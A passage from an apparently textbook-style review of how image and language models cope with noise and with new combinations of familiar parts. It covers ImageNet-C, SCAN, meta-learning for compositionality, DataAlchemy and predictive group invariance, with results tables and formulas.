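To find out how much evidence the distortions left, Li and colleagues trained a large model on distorted images and compared its accuracy before and after the training. One distortion covered the photograph with geometric shapes, and another with "stickers", small patches cut from other photographs.

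| Severity | Shapes, before training on them | Shapes, after | Stickers, before training on them | Stickers, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.9% | 99.4% | 97.3% | 98.8% |
| 2 | 11.2% | 98.6% | 77.8% | 96.5% |
| 3 | 6.7% | 93.6% | 28.7% | 63.7% |
| 4 | 6.6% | 85.9% | 14.9% | 31.8% |
| 5 | 6.3% | 73.7% | 8.1% | 14.3% |

At the highest severity, the model was close to chance on both distortions before training. After training, it identified most of the objects behind shapes but very few of those behind stickers. The model initially failed on shapes mostly because they were unfamiliar, while the most severe stickers seem to have left little to learn from. A better-trained model might have identified more objects, so these scores are only a lower limit on what an ideal observer could do.

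Both distortions hid more than 90% of the object at that severity. Li and colleagues suspect that models identify such images partly from whatever background is still visible. For example, a strip of water is good evidence for a boat when the boat is covered. Relying on the background would make a model less accurate if the boat were pasted into a desert, so a shortcut that helps under noise can lower accuracy on new combinations.

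### How ImageNet-C measures robustness to noise

Because severity matters so much, a useful test has to cover a range of it. The best-known one is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, made by altering ImageNet photographs in 15 ways:

- Noise: Gaussian noise, shot noise and impulse noise
- Blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
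- Weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- Digital: contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression

ImageNet-C has 15 corruptions at five severities each, which makes 75 test conditions. Only three of the corruptions are random pixel noise. They include shot noise, which imitates the randomness of light reaching a camera, and impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values. A score on ImageNet-C therefore mostly reflects other kinds of disturbance.

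Some corruptions are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a model's errors by those of AlexNet, an image network from 2012. For corruption c, the corruption error is

CE_c = (E_1,c + E_2,c + E_3,c + E_4,c + E_5,c) / (A_1,c + A_2,c + A_3,c + A_4,c + A_5,c)

where E_s,c is the model's error rate at severity s and A_s,c is AlexNet's. If a model's five error rates add up to 2.5 and AlexNet's add up to 4, the corruption error is 62.5%. The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average over all 15 corruptions, and lower is better.

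In 2019 the standard network ResNet-50 had an mCE of 76.7, which is not the percentage of images it got wrong. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (Rusak, Schott and colleagues, 2020) later reported its accuracy as 39.2% on ImageNet-C and 76.1% on clean photographs.

A model can also lower its mCE just by becoming more accurate on clean images. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore added a relative version, which subtracts each network's clean error rate from its five error rates on corrupted images before dividing. By that measure, networks had become slightly less robust between AlexNet and ResNet, even though their mCE had improved a lot.

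Averaging over severities can hide changes that matter for comparing shifts. *CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) used an image generator to apply 14 weather and style shifts at gradually increasing strength, and tested more than 40 classifiers. For painting style, a vision transformer (an image model that processes a picture as a sequence of square patches) did better than its rivals at low strength and worse at high strength. These shifts aren't random noise, but the result shows that even the ranking of models can depend on severity.

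Dünkel and colleagues also recorded failure points, the lowest strength at which a model misclassifies a given image. Failures built up gradually with snow, but many models failed abruptly at about the same strength of cartoon style, perhaps because ImageNet has a "comic book" class. If so, the style acted as evidence for a wrong answer, much as a recombined colour does.

### Current image models

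The scores from 2019 are now mainly of historical interest. *DINOv3* (2025) introduced a model trained on images alone and reports an ImageNet-C score of 19.6, compared with 24.1 for its predecessor DINOv2 and 30.0 for SigLIP 2. These scores can be compared with each other, but it isn't safe to compare them with ResNet-50's 76.7 because researchers don't always divide by AlexNet's errors. The scores don't simply follow accuracy on clean photographs, where SigLIP 2 was slightly more accurate than DINOv3, at 89.1% against 88.4%.

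High scores on ImageNet-C are no longer proof that a model can handle unfamiliar noise. Li and colleagues searched LAION-400M for the names of its corruptions and easily found similar images. A model trained on web images has probably seen plenty of blurred, grainy and badly compressed photographs, so much of ImageNet-C is hardly a shift for that model. Li and colleagues therefore made their own distortions deliberately strange.

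The largest of these surveys covered only Gaussian noise. *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (Kim, Kawano and colleagues, 2025) tested 1,174 pretrained models on ImageNet photographs with and without the noise. Noise lowered the accuracy of the 29 vision transformers in the main comparison by 9 to 48 percentage points. Two models of the same size were both about 84% accurate on clean photographs, but with noise one was 71.2% accurate and the other 54.9%.

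Four design choices were associated with better robustness: larger patches or filters in the first layer, lower image resolution, average pooling instead of max pooling, and training on labelled images instead of CLIP's captions. The first three can reduce noise by averaging. Averaging a k × k square of pixels with independent noise divides the noise variance by k², so doubling the square's width cuts the variance to a quarter. Shrinking an image with proper smoothing has a similar effect. Max pooling, by contrast, keeps the largest value in a group, which noise has often pushed up. Kim and colleagues trace CLIP's weakness largely to how it rescales pixel values, which can amplify noise.

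They measured robustness mainly by how many places a model rose in the ranking when they added noise, which can be misleading. In one pair of models, the version with larger patches rose 506 places and the one with smaller patches rose 375. But the larger-patch version was less accurate under noise, at 58.4% against 62.2%, because it had started from a lower score. Their controlled experiments with ResNet-50 are better evidence, since larger filters raised accuracy on noisy images.

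None of this averaging should help much with a recombined colour, which doesn't cancel out across a patch as random noise does.

### From one kind of noise to another

When Geirhos and colleagues trained a separate network on each type of image distortion, each network classified images with that distortion better than people did. This ability often didn't carry over to other distortions. Networks trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns some pixels black or white, were close to chance on uniform noise, and vice versa, even though the two look much alike to most people.

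More variety in training didn't solve the problem. Networks trained on eight kinds of image, with either uniform or salt-and-pepper noise left out, were only 11% to 14% accurate on the noise left out. A network trained on that noise scored above 70%, so the images clearly contained enough information to classify them. The low scores were therefore a failure to generalise and, by the definitions used here, the shift was non-systematic.

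Rusak and colleagues later got more encouraging results with lighter noise. They took a ResNet-50 trained on clean photographs and trained it further on batches in which half the images had Gaussian noise. On the ImageNet-C corruptions that aren't noise, such as blur and fog, accuracy rose from 42.3% to 47.1%. Accuracy on clean images hardly changed. The typical amount of uniform noise needed to change the network's answer also nearly doubled, although the network had trained only on Gaussian noise.

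These results don't directly contradict the earlier ones. Rusak and colleagues point out that the 2018 experiments used far more severe noise. Gaussian and uniform noise also both add a random amount to every pixel, which makes them more alike than uniform and salt-and-pepper noise. The amount of training noise mattered too. Results were best at a standard deviation of about 0.5, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1.

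Their strongest method used a second network to search for the kind of pixel noise that most confused the classifier, while the classifier trained to resist it. After this training, the typical amount of uniform noise needed to change an answer was about three and a half times as large. But a ResNet-50 trained against tiny changes designed for each image scored 29.1% on ImageNet-C, ten points below the ordinary version.

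### Combining corruptions

An image can be both blurred and grainy. If a model was trained on blurred images and grainy images but never on images with both problems, then an image with both is a systematic shift, because it combines familiar kinds of noise in a new way.

Mason, Sasaki and colleagues (2023), in *Modularity Trumps Invariance for Compositional Robustness*, tested this with six image alterations: reduced contrast, blur, impulse noise, inverted colours, a quarter turn and a swirl. They trained networks on clean images and on images with one alteration each. They then tested the networks on 160 sequences of two to six alterations, applied to handwritten characters, everyday objects and faces. If we ignore order, there are 64 possible combinations, including no alteration, and training covered only seven of them.

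The networks were almost as accurate on single alterations as on clean images. They did much better than chance on pairs and fairly well on sequences of three, but rarely beat chance on sequences of five or six. Every class had the same alterations in training, so no alteration was a clue to the class. The experiment therefore tests missing combinations without a misleading correlation.

On the longer sequences, networks could fail because the combination is new or because information has been lost. Blurring an image, lowering its contrast and then adding impulse noise may leave very little to recognise. Some of the pairs are more informative. Inverting an image's colours and turning it on its side, for example, destroys no information, so an ideal observer would lose no accuracy. The ordinary networks were still less accurate on every pair than on clean images.

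Mason and colleagues tried two remedies. Training the network to represent an image the same way regardless of the alteration helped only a little. Adding a separate module to undo each alteration worked better in almost every case. But someone had to specify which alterations were present so that the network could apply the right modules, and the results varied considerably between training runs. The main comparison shows one of three runs, which the researchers chose as the most instructive, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

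Whether a test image counts as noise or as a new combination depends on the training data as well as the image. A blurred, grainy photograph is a noise shift for a model trained only on clean images. It is a new combination for a model trained on blur and grain separately, and in-distribution for one trained on them together.

### Why training with noise is cheap

If developers know what kind of noise to expect, they can usually generate it. A program can add fresh static to every training image and keep the existing label, so nobody has to collect or label new photographs.

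The benefit is partly that the model practises on noisy images, but there is also a mathematical effect. Take a single input value x with loss L(x), and add a small random amount δ. The loss becomes approximately

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + δL′(x) + ½δ²L″(x)

where L′ is the slope of the loss and L″ is its curvature. If δ averages zero and has standard deviation σ, the middle term disappears on average:

average loss ≈ L(x) + ½σ²L″(x)

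Training with noise therefore adds a penalty on curvature. It favours solutions in which a small change to the input doesn't cause a sharp rise in error. Doubling the noise level makes the penalty four times as large.

In 1995 Christopher Bishop showed that this amounts to a form of regularisation, adding a penalty to the loss to discourage needlessly complicated solutions. For example, with squared error, L = (f(x) − y)², where f(x) is the prediction and y the correct value, half the curvature is f′(x)² + (f(x) − y)f″(x). If the predictions are right on average, the second term averages to zero and the penalty is σ²f′(x)², which is larger where the output changes quickly with the input.

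Other kinds of noise produce different penalties. *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance* (Wiemann, Melchior and Saydjari, 2026) derives the penalty for impulse noise, which doesn't average to zero. If each pixel has a probability p of becoming black or white at random, a pixel with value x changes by p(½ − x) on average, so bright pixels get darker and dark ones brighter. The slope term therefore no longer disappears, and its weight is greatest for very bright and very dark pixels. This may be one reason resistance to one kind of noise only partly carries over to another.

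Training only on noisy images can lower accuracy on clean ones. Wiemann and colleagues avoided this by adding noise in only about one of every five passes through the data. When they trained a network with Gaussian noise on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, its error rate on corrupted images fell from 52.6% to 47.5%. With the noise corruptions left out of the test, the rate fell from 47.1% to 43.2%. The error rate on clean images also fell slightly, from 25.7% to 24.9%, and the method added almost no computation.

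Training with noise is not the most effective remedy for corruption in general. AugMix, an existing method that mixes several altered versions of each training image, reduced the same error rate to 36.9% without added noise and to 35.3% with added Gaussian noise.

Training with noise also leaves a shortcut in place if the noise affects all the features equally. In the two-feature example, equal noise on shape and colour doesn't change their relative value as evidence, so the best weights stay in the same ratio and swapping the colours harms performance as much as before.

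## Do language models show the same pattern?

Small networks trained from scratch on artificial languages often score close to zero on new combinations, even when they have learned every part. Large language models pass the best-known tests of this kind, partly because their training text already contains many of the combinations. When researchers tested the same language models on both new combinations and noise, new combinations lowered performance more unless the noise was fairly heavy.

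### Jumping twice

SCAN, the set of navigation commands that Lake and Baroni introduced in 2018, requires a network to translate a command into a sequence of actions. For example:

jump opposite left and walk thrice → LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK

"Opposite left" means turning left twice before acting, and "thrice" means doing something three times. With 13 words and six actions, the grammar produces 20,910 commands, each with exactly one correct answer.

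Lake and Baroni trained 180 versions of recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time, and divided the commands between training and testing in several ways. These are the best average scores:

| Test commands | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| A random fifth of all commands | 99.8% |
| New phrases containing "turn left" | 90.3% |
| Commands that need longer action sequences than any in training | 20.8% |
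| New phrases containing "jump" | 1.2% |

The commands in the random test were also new, but their parts had appeared in very similar contexts during training. For instance, each half of "jump opposite right after walk around right thrice" occurred in many training commands. One network reached about 93% accuracy after training on only 4% of the commands.

For the "jump" test, the training data included "jump" only as a command by itself, but it included "run twice", "walk opposite left" and all the other phrases built from the remaining verbs. So "jump twice" was a new combination of two familiar words, and almost every network failed on it.

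Like "jump", "turn left" appeared in training only by itself, yet many of the networks could use it in new phrases. Lake and Baroni's explanation is that the action LTURN also occurs in the answers to other commands, such as "walk left". The networks had therefore been trained to produce LTURN as part of a longer sequence, but they had never been trained to do this with JUMP.

The networks' internal representations fit this explanation. In one network, the cosine similarity between "run" and "look" was 0.73, while the command closest to "jump" had a similarity of only 0.15. The network had learned what "twice" does to a group of similar verbs but represented "jump" as unrelated to them.

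Even the successful networks failed in odd ways. One could carry out "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left". A person who understood the longer command would be very unlikely to fail on the shorter one.

Adding some of the missing cases helped, as it did with the coloured digits. With 8 different phrases containing "jump" in training, accuracy on the remaining ones was 38.3%. It rose to 77.8% with 16 phrases and 88.4% with 32. Lake and Baroni point out that a learner would not need these extra examples if it had worked out the rules.

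Lake and Baroni found a similar problem in a small English-to-French translation model. After training on 1,000 repetitions of "I am daxy", with the invented translation "je suis daxiste", the model could translate only one of eight simple variations, such as "you are not daxy". It translated all eight correctly when "daxy" was replaced with "tired", which had appeared in 80 different constructions during training.

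### What SCAN can still show

The "jump" test may require a generalisation that the training data don't support. Lake and Baroni noted that nothing in training showed the network that jumping was the same sort of action as walking. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018), a direct reply, argued that SCAN doesn't necessarily test strong generalisation.

A follow-up study removed this difficulty by testing new arrangements of words that had each already appeared in phrases, such as "jump around right". According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), the follow-up study found considerably more evidence of systematic generalisation but still concluded that the networks did not learn compositionally. Convolutional networks later did better on SCAN, though their errors followed no clear rule.

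SCAN is now mainly of historical interest for large language models. In *ORDER*, Sathi and Tiwari (2026) note that modern models largely succeed on it because its rules occur in ordinary text. Training data drawn from much of the web contains "jump twice" and many similar phrases, so the combinations SCAN leaves out of its training set are not new to these models.

The test remains hard for a network trained only on SCAN's training data. *Critical Windows of Complexity Control* (2026) reports that small two-layer transformers got every command in the "jump" test wrong under each of four training schedules. The newer architecture did not solve the problem by itself, so much of the change since 2018 seems to come from the training data.

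### Practising with new words

In 2018, Lake and Baroni suggested that a network might learn to recombine words if it practised on many small languages with similar rules. They implemented this idea in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023) and called it meta-learning for compositionality.

Each training example, or episode, contains a few phrases from an invented language with their meanings, followed by a phrase to interpret. Suppose "dax" means a red circle, "fep" a blue circle and "dax blicket" three red circles. The network then has to work out that "fep blicket" means three blue circles. In the next episode, "blicket" might mean something else, so the network can't rely on memorised meanings and has to use the examples in the current episode.

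Lake and Baroni gave 25 people the same kind of task, with 14 examples to study and 10 new phrases. People answered 80.7% correctly. The best trained transformer answered 100% correctly when it gave its most likely answers, and 82.4% when it sampled answers from its own probabilities. It also made some of the same mistakes as people, such as translating each word into exactly one circle, because its training included errors like theirs.

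A version of the method that repeatedly swapped the meanings of words during training also reduced the error rate to below 1% on SCAN's tests of new word combinations. Like mixing the colours of the digits, swapping meanings stops a fixed association from being right every time.

Goodale and Mascarenhas found that the network that had got every answer right failed on many other phrases of similar difficulty. They generated 100 random phrases using the same three rules as the original test, and tried each with every assignment of words to colours. The network was right under every assignment for 51 phrases, under some for 24, and under none for 25.

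One phrase that the network failed on was very similar to one it could handle. In these languages, "x surround y" means x, y, x, and "x after y" means y followed by x. "Red surround blue after blue thrice" therefore means three blue circles, then red, blue, red. The network gave this answer for only 46% of the assignments, or 64% when Goodale and Mascarenhas shuffled the order of the examples. If a second possible reading of the phrase is also counted as correct, these figures rise to 70% and 86%.

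Accuracy also depended on which colour was missing from the example phrases, although it shouldn't have. The network got this type of phrase right 62% of the time when the missing colour was green, but only 16% of the time when it was yellow.

The network failed more completely when the rules changed slightly. Its original training included words that repeat something two to eight times. It could not learn a word that repeats something once or nine times, or even copy an answer already given in the examples for such a word. When Goodale and Mascarenhas trained a new network without any rule that repeats something four times, it didn't reliably learn one either.

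Repeating something nine times is more like an unseen value than a new combination, so the failures with the original rules are better evidence about recombination. Nobody has shown that people would do better on these phrases, though Goodale and Mascarenhas strongly expect they would. Woydt and Wüst (2025) similarly conclude in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* that current meta-learning systems can do such tasks, if at all, only under a very narrow definition of meta-learning.

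The method does work outside invented languages. In *Compositional-ARC*, Mondorf, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used it on puzzles in which a shape's form, its colour and the presence of a neighbouring shape each trigger a change, such as a rotation or a shift. The network saw examples of the changes singly and in pairs, then had to apply all three together. The test used sets of changes that had never occurred together in training.

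A network with 5.7 million parameters (adjustable weights) clearly beat o3-mini, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which were leading general-purpose models in early 2025. But the small network had been trained on almost 83,000 episodes of the same type of puzzle, while the larger models were given only the examples in the prompt. An 8-billion-parameter model that was trained further at test time did about as well as the small network.

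### Behaviour, and the reason for it

A network that passed all these tests would still not meet Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge, which was to explain systematic behaviour. Goodale and Mascarenhas accept that designers could build a symbolic system that understands "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" but not "Bill introduced Claire to Ann", though only by adding a special restriction. A network can have gaps like this without such a restriction, so its architecture alone doesn't explain why it behaves systematically when it does.

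One possible defence of the network is that people are inconsistent too. Someone might stumble over a sentence about Bill because of a bad experience with a person of that name. Cognitive scientists therefore distinguish competence, the underlying ability, from performance on a particular occasion. Goodale and Mascarenhas reply that the failures they report come from the version of the network trained only on correct answers, without human-like errors, so if any version modelled pure competence, it would be that one.

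Researchers can also look inside a model for evidence of a reusable ability. In *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026) asked two fairly small language models which words in a sentence "not" applies to. For "I do not call customer service often", the correct answer is "call customer service often".

With ten examples in the prompt, Qwen3-4B copied the right words 76.0% of the time. When it had to give only the last of those words, it was right 32.6% of the time. A person who can do the first task can do the second, so this is a failure of systematic behaviour. GPT-J-6B, an older model, scored 56.9% and 24.5% on the same two tasks.

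Yanaka and Yamamoto then extracted a pattern of internal activity that represented each task and inserted it while the model read a new sentence without examples. If the pattern captures the task in a general way, the model should now be able to do it. When the task was to find the negative word, GPT-J answered correctly in about 90% of the cases it could solve with examples, and Qwen3 in about 80%. For finding the words that the negation applies to, the figure was between 0% and 50%. The models appear to have a reusable representation of the easier task and at best a partial one of the harder task.

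### When the parts interfere with each other

In SCAN, each word contributes almost the same thing to every answer. *What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?* (Qi, Ye and Bian, 2026) argues that this leaves out much of what makes recombination hard. In the paper's puzzle, TranSGrid, a model sees two six-by-six boards of digits and must find a sequence of actions that turns the first into the second. Each action shifts or swaps whole rows or columns, or rotates a two-by-two block. Any sequence that works counts as correct.

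A later action can undo most of an earlier one, so a sequence of five might change only a few cells. Qi and colleagues defined 12 short sequences of this kind and built them into many of the TranSGrid puzzles. An ordinary test set, by contrast, came from the same procedure as the development data.

They trained seven transformers, with 1 million to 88 million parameters, on 30 million puzzles whose reference solutions had one to nine actions. The largest model got these results when it gave a single answer to each puzzle:

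| Test | Actions in the reference solution | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test set | 1–12 | 79.6% |
| TranSGrid, all puzzles | 1–12 | 55.3% |
| TranSGrid, easy | 1–4 | 95.9% |
| TranSGrid, medium | 5–8 | 54.3% |
| TranSGrid, hard | 9–12 | 15.8% |

The 15.8% figure overstates the difficulty of recombination, because most of the hard puzzles have longer reference solutions than any in training. The medium puzzles are better evidence, since all their solution lengths appeared in training. Qi and colleagues also compared puzzles of equal solution length and found a substantial performance gap between TranSGrid and the ordinary test set, even at lengths within the training range.

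To test whether interference was responsible, they made a version in which the actions affected separate parts of the board. The largest model solved 78.4%, almost the same as on the ordinary test set. This fits the earlier finding that models do best when the contributions of the parts add up. But separating the actions also makes each one's effect easier to see, which may explain some of the improvement.

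In another version, the model received every action except the last, much as a SCAN command states what to do. The largest model solved 65.3% of these puzzles, or 78.4% when allowed eight answers. Much of the difficulty is evidently in working out which actions to combine, which SCAN hardly tests.

All seven models are tiny by current standards, and size helped considerably. A model with 11 million parameters scored 39 points lower on TranSGrid than on the ordinary test set, while the 88-million-parameter model scored 24 points lower.

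### New combinations and noise in the same models

*Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2025) contains the closest comparison of the two shifts in text. In chain-of-thought reasoning, a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. Zhao and colleagues built DataAlchemy, an artificial environment in which models transform short strings of letters and show each step.

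The tasks use two operations. One moves every letter 13 places through the alphabet, so APPL becomes NCCY. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPL becomes PPLA. Each task applies two operations in a row. To test new combinations, Zhao and colleagues trained models on three of the four possible pairs and tested them on the fourth.

Models trained from scratch were right 100% of the time on familiar pairs and 0.01% of the time on the new one. Zhao and colleagues also trained two existing language models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B, on the same kind of task. Separately, they inserted, deleted or replaced parts of the prompt in otherwise familiar tasks. The scores below count an answer only if every step was right:

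| Test | LLaMA3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar pairs, no noise | 100% | 100% |
| New pair | 8.5% | 0.01% |
| 5% noise | 32.3% | 10.0% |
| 10% noise | 17.7% | 5.1% |
| 15% noise | 9.3% | 2.4% |
| 20% noise | 4.7% | 1.2% |
| 30% noise | 1.1% | 0.2% |

For LLaMA3, the new pair was harder than noise at levels up to 15%, but easier than noise at 20% and above. For Qwen3, it was harder than noise at every level tested. As with images, which shift is harder depends on how severe the noise is, but here even light noise greatly reduced performance.

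Neither side of this comparison is entirely free of confounds. The four pairs form a two-by-two grid, and training leaves one cell empty, so the gap is also misleading, as it was with the missing blond women. A model that never sees the alphabet operation twice in a row could learn the rule that the other operation always follows it.

The errors look very much like the result of such a rule. In the models trained from scratch, the intermediate step was always right and only the final answer was wrong. Applying the alphabet operation twice to APPL gives NCCY and then APPL again. Zhao and colleagues found that the models instead reproduced the most similar pair of operations they had learned, which would give CCYN. The models had learned both operations but followed the familiar sequence, like the robots that picked up an object correctly but took it to the old destination.

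The noise tests also introduce difficulties other than noise. Inserting or deleting a letter changes the length of the string, and models trained only on four-letter strings got every three-letter and five-letter string wrong even without noise. Replacing a letter with a meaningless symbol removes information the model needs, because nothing else in a random string reveals the missing letter. Inserted symbols were also new to the model, so these tests partly measure how it handles unseen values.

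A model can give the right answer even when it fails to recombine what it learned. In a related experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained models to apply the two basic operations in one order and tested them on the other. The models got every final answer right, because the order doesn't affect the result, but got every intermediate step wrong, because they still applied the operations in the order they had learned. When Zhao and colleagues used string reversal, for which order does matter, the models got every final answer wrong too.

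Models quickly learned the missing type of task with further training on data in which only about 0.015% of the examples showed it. Rare counterexamples had a similar effect on the digit networks.

Zhao and colleagues explain all these results by the distance between training and test data, and they prove a bound of the form

test error ≤ training error + 2B × Δ + sampling error

where B is the largest possible error on one example and Δ measures how far apart the two distributions are, from 0 to 1. If no test task occurred in training, Δ is 1 whether the task is a new combination or an entirely new operation. The bound is then at least 2B, twice the largest possible error. It is compatible with the failures but can't explain why one kind of shift is worse than another.

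### Typing errors and scrambled letters

Spelling errors are much easier to correct in ordinary sentences than in random letters, because the surrounding words usually show what the misspelled word should be. But a typing error can be a bigger change for a language model than for a person, because most models process text as tokens, which are usually common words or pieces of rarer ones. Writing "becuase" for "because" swaps only two letters, but it may replace one familiar token with several that rarely occur together.

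In *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation* (2017), Yonatan Belinkov and Yonatan Bisk tested leading neural translation systems of the time on text with real spelling mistakes and scrambled letters. The systems failed on moderately noisy text that people could read easily. Training on noisy text helped, and one network that took individual letters as input learned to handle several kinds of noise at once.

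This weakness is much smaller in large language models. In *Unnatural Error Correction* (2023), Qi Cao and colleagues scrambled all the letters within each word of a sentence and asked GPT-4 to restore the original, which it did almost perfectly. Web text contains many spelling mistakes, so a moderate number of them is hardly a distribution shift for a model trained on it.

### Large pretrained models

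Recombination is hard to test in a model trained on much of the web, because nobody outside the developer can check which combinations it has seen. Researchers therefore invent new material. Sathi and Tiwari wrote about 340,000 tokens of fictional physics, in which the colours, shapes and textures of objects determine the order in which a robot can safely move them.

Without this material, GPT-4.1 put 44% of pairs of objects in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. This suggests that everyday associations led the model to wrong answers, but it doesn't show a failure to recombine, since the model had no way to know the rules. When GPT-4.1 could look up the rules, it answered 86% of the multiple-choice questions about ordering correctly.

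Sathi and Tiwari also trained small language models on the fictional text. The best versions improved by 18 to 26 percentage points both on scenes described in the text and on new scenes, with a difference of at most 5 points between the two. So these models could apply learned rules to new arrangements of familiar objects. However, the new scenes were not designed to be misleading, so the test is more like SCAN's random split than its "jump" test.

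Recombination becomes harder as the number of parts grows. *Learning Simple Test-Time Environments for LLM Web Agents* (2026) combined familiar parts of web pages into new tasks. Going from three parts to eight lowered GPT-4o-mini's success rate from 97% to 46% and Qwen3-8B's from 85% to 19%. If each part had carried an independent risk of error, the rates for eight parts would have been about 92% and 65%. The larger drop suggests that the parts made each other harder, perhaps because the models had to navigate more crowded pages. Adding a method for adapting to the pages raised the models' success rates to 88% and 61%.

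*Primitives and Paths* (2026) likewise reports that small language models could carry out single steps reliably but struggled to choose between them and move from one to the next. Conversely, a model may show a skill only in a longer task, so a test of isolated steps may miss it.

Most of these results come from small models or from large ones that were no longer leading by late 2026, so they are a poor guide to what the best models can do now. GPT-4, for example, scored only 58% on Lake and Baroni's invented-language task in 2023. More recently, the GPT-6 agent in the robot tests described earlier followed new instructions far more reliably than the specialised robot policies.

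Known words can also have misleading associations, much like the colours of the digits. In *Code over Words*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) studied this with a puzzle game whose rules can change, so that lava may be safe or the player may control a wall. "Lava" and "safe" are both familiar words, but in ordinary text lava is nearly always associated with danger.

Xu and colleagues tested models from three older families, with up to 70 billion parameters, on 45 situations from the game. They compared the probabilities of two continuations, one that followed the stated rule and one that followed the usual association. Llama-3-70B gave the rule-following continuation 18 percentage points less probability than the usual one, and it relied on the association more strongly than the 8-billion-parameter version did. When the same rules were written as computer code, the 70-billion-parameter model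 favoured the correct continuation by 29 points. The model could evidently use the new pairing, but ordinary wording made the old association harder to override.

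## Can training make models handle new combinations?

If a shortcut makes a model fail on new combinations, training the model to rely on it less should reduce those failures. One such method eliminated almost all of them on coloured digits. The gains were smaller on less artificial images, and most of these methods need at least a few training examples where the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

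### Matching predictions between groups

Ahmed and colleagues' method, predictive group invariance, aims to make a network give similar answers for 5s in the majority and minority groups.

They first train a network normally for one epoch, which is one pass through the training data. By then it should have learned the shortcut but not much else. For each class, a small extra network then sorts the images into two groups, without labels showing which images follow the shortcut. It is trained to find the split that most exposes the early network's reliance on colour. The early network would do better if it were more confident on red 3s and less confident on 3s in other colours, so the best split separates the two. Elliot Creager and colleagues introduced this sorting method in 2020.

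The inferred groups matched the true ones for 97% of the digits and 98% of the objects on flat colours, but only 80% of the objects on scenes. Putting every image in the majority group would also have scored about 80%.

Training then continues with a penalty added to the usual loss:

L = ℓ + λ Σ_c KL(Q_c ‖ P_c)

Here ℓ is the ordinary loss, the sum runs over the classes c, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. P_c is the network's average prediction for majority images of class c, with one probability for each possible answer, and Q_c is the same for minority images. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

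KL(Q ‖ P) = Σ_y Q(y) log(Q(y) / P(y))

Suppose there are three possible answers, and the average prediction for majority 3s is 98% for the right answer and 1% for each of the others. If the average for minority 3s is 60%, 20% and 20%, the penalty for that class is about 0.90. If the minority average improves to 90%, 5% and 5%, the penalty falls to 0.08.

The order of Q and P matters. This order gives a large value when the minority prediction puts weight on answers that have almost none in the majority prediction, so training with it moves the minority prediction towards the majority one, which is usually correct. *Robustness, Evaluation and Adaptation of Machine Learning Models in the Wild* (2023) notes that which order to use is less clear when every group contains a bias.

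Matching the averages alone would not remove a shortcut. A network that correctly identified majority digits by colour and minority digits by shape would have a penalty close to zero. The method probably works because the penalty starts early in training, while the network is still much worse on the minority group. Shape helps in both groups, so learning it reduces both the penalty and the ordinary loss. The penalty also does not update the network's last layer, so training can reduce it only by changing the features the network extracts.

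### How well it worked

Ahmed and colleagues compared their method with several others, using the same inferred groups:

- Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) penalises a network if rescaling its outputs would reduce the loss within a group.
- Risk extrapolation (REx) penalises variation in the average loss between groups.
- Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) gives more weight to whichever group has the higher loss.
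- Feature matching makes the internal features of each class similar in both groups.

The table shows accuracy on recombined colours or scenes, with in-distribution accuracy in brackets.

| Method | Digits in colours | Objects on colours | Objects on scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 38.7% (99.6%) | 1.1% (90.6%) | 29.2% (81.1%) |
| IRM | 55.2% (99.5%) | 2.1% (91.6%) | 28.8% (80.9%) |
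| REx | 71.2% (99.0%) | 2.7% (91.7%) | 29.6% (81.6%) |
| Group DRO | 79.2% (89.5%) | 43.2% (43.1%) | 31.8% (76.1%) |
| Feature matching | 97.9% (99.4%) | 27.4% (89.9%) | 35.9% (79.6%) |
| Predictive group invariance | 98.5% (99.1%) | 51.6% (78.2%) | 36.3% (75.0%) |

The digit result strongly supports the shortcut explanation. Nearly all of the failure disappeared, even though the training images were unchanged and still contained none of the test combinations. Accuracy on unseen colours rose to about the same level, from 53.3% to 98.6%. The network also became much better at signalling uncertainty when given an unfamiliar digit in a familiar colour, as one would expect if it had stopped identifying digits by colour.

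Objects on flat colours were harder. Group DRO scored between 41% and 43% on familiar, unseen and recombined backgrounds, so it seems to have almost stopped using the background, but it misclassified more than half of the objects. Removing a shortcut only helps as far as the network can learn the harder feature, and here it had just 800 small training images of each kind of object. Predictive group invariance did better overall, but it was 27 percentage points less accurate on recombined backgrounds than on familiar ones.

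Predictive group invariance raised accuracy on recombined scenes by only 7 points, and its in-distribution accuracy fell by 6. Feature matching gained almost as much and lost less than 2 points in-distribution. The gain from predictive group invariance was small partly because the examples were poorly sorted into groups. With the true groups, it reached 42.7% on recombined scenes, although its in-distribution accuracy fell further, to 70.6%.

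Some of the advantage on digits may come from comparing the groups within each class. When Ahmed and colleagues changed REx to do the same, its accuracy on recombined digits rose from 71.2% to 80.0%.

Piratla, Netrapalli and Sarawagi (2021), in *Focus on the Common Good*, independently tested predictive group invariance with known groups. They measured worst-group accuracy (accuracy on the group where the model does worst). On Waterbirds, the method scored 85.8%, compared with 61.2% for ordinary training and 86.9% for reweighting, which gives small groups more weight. It was clearly better than both only on a version of the coloured digits. All the groups in these tests occurred in training, which suits reweighting.

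### Choosing the settings

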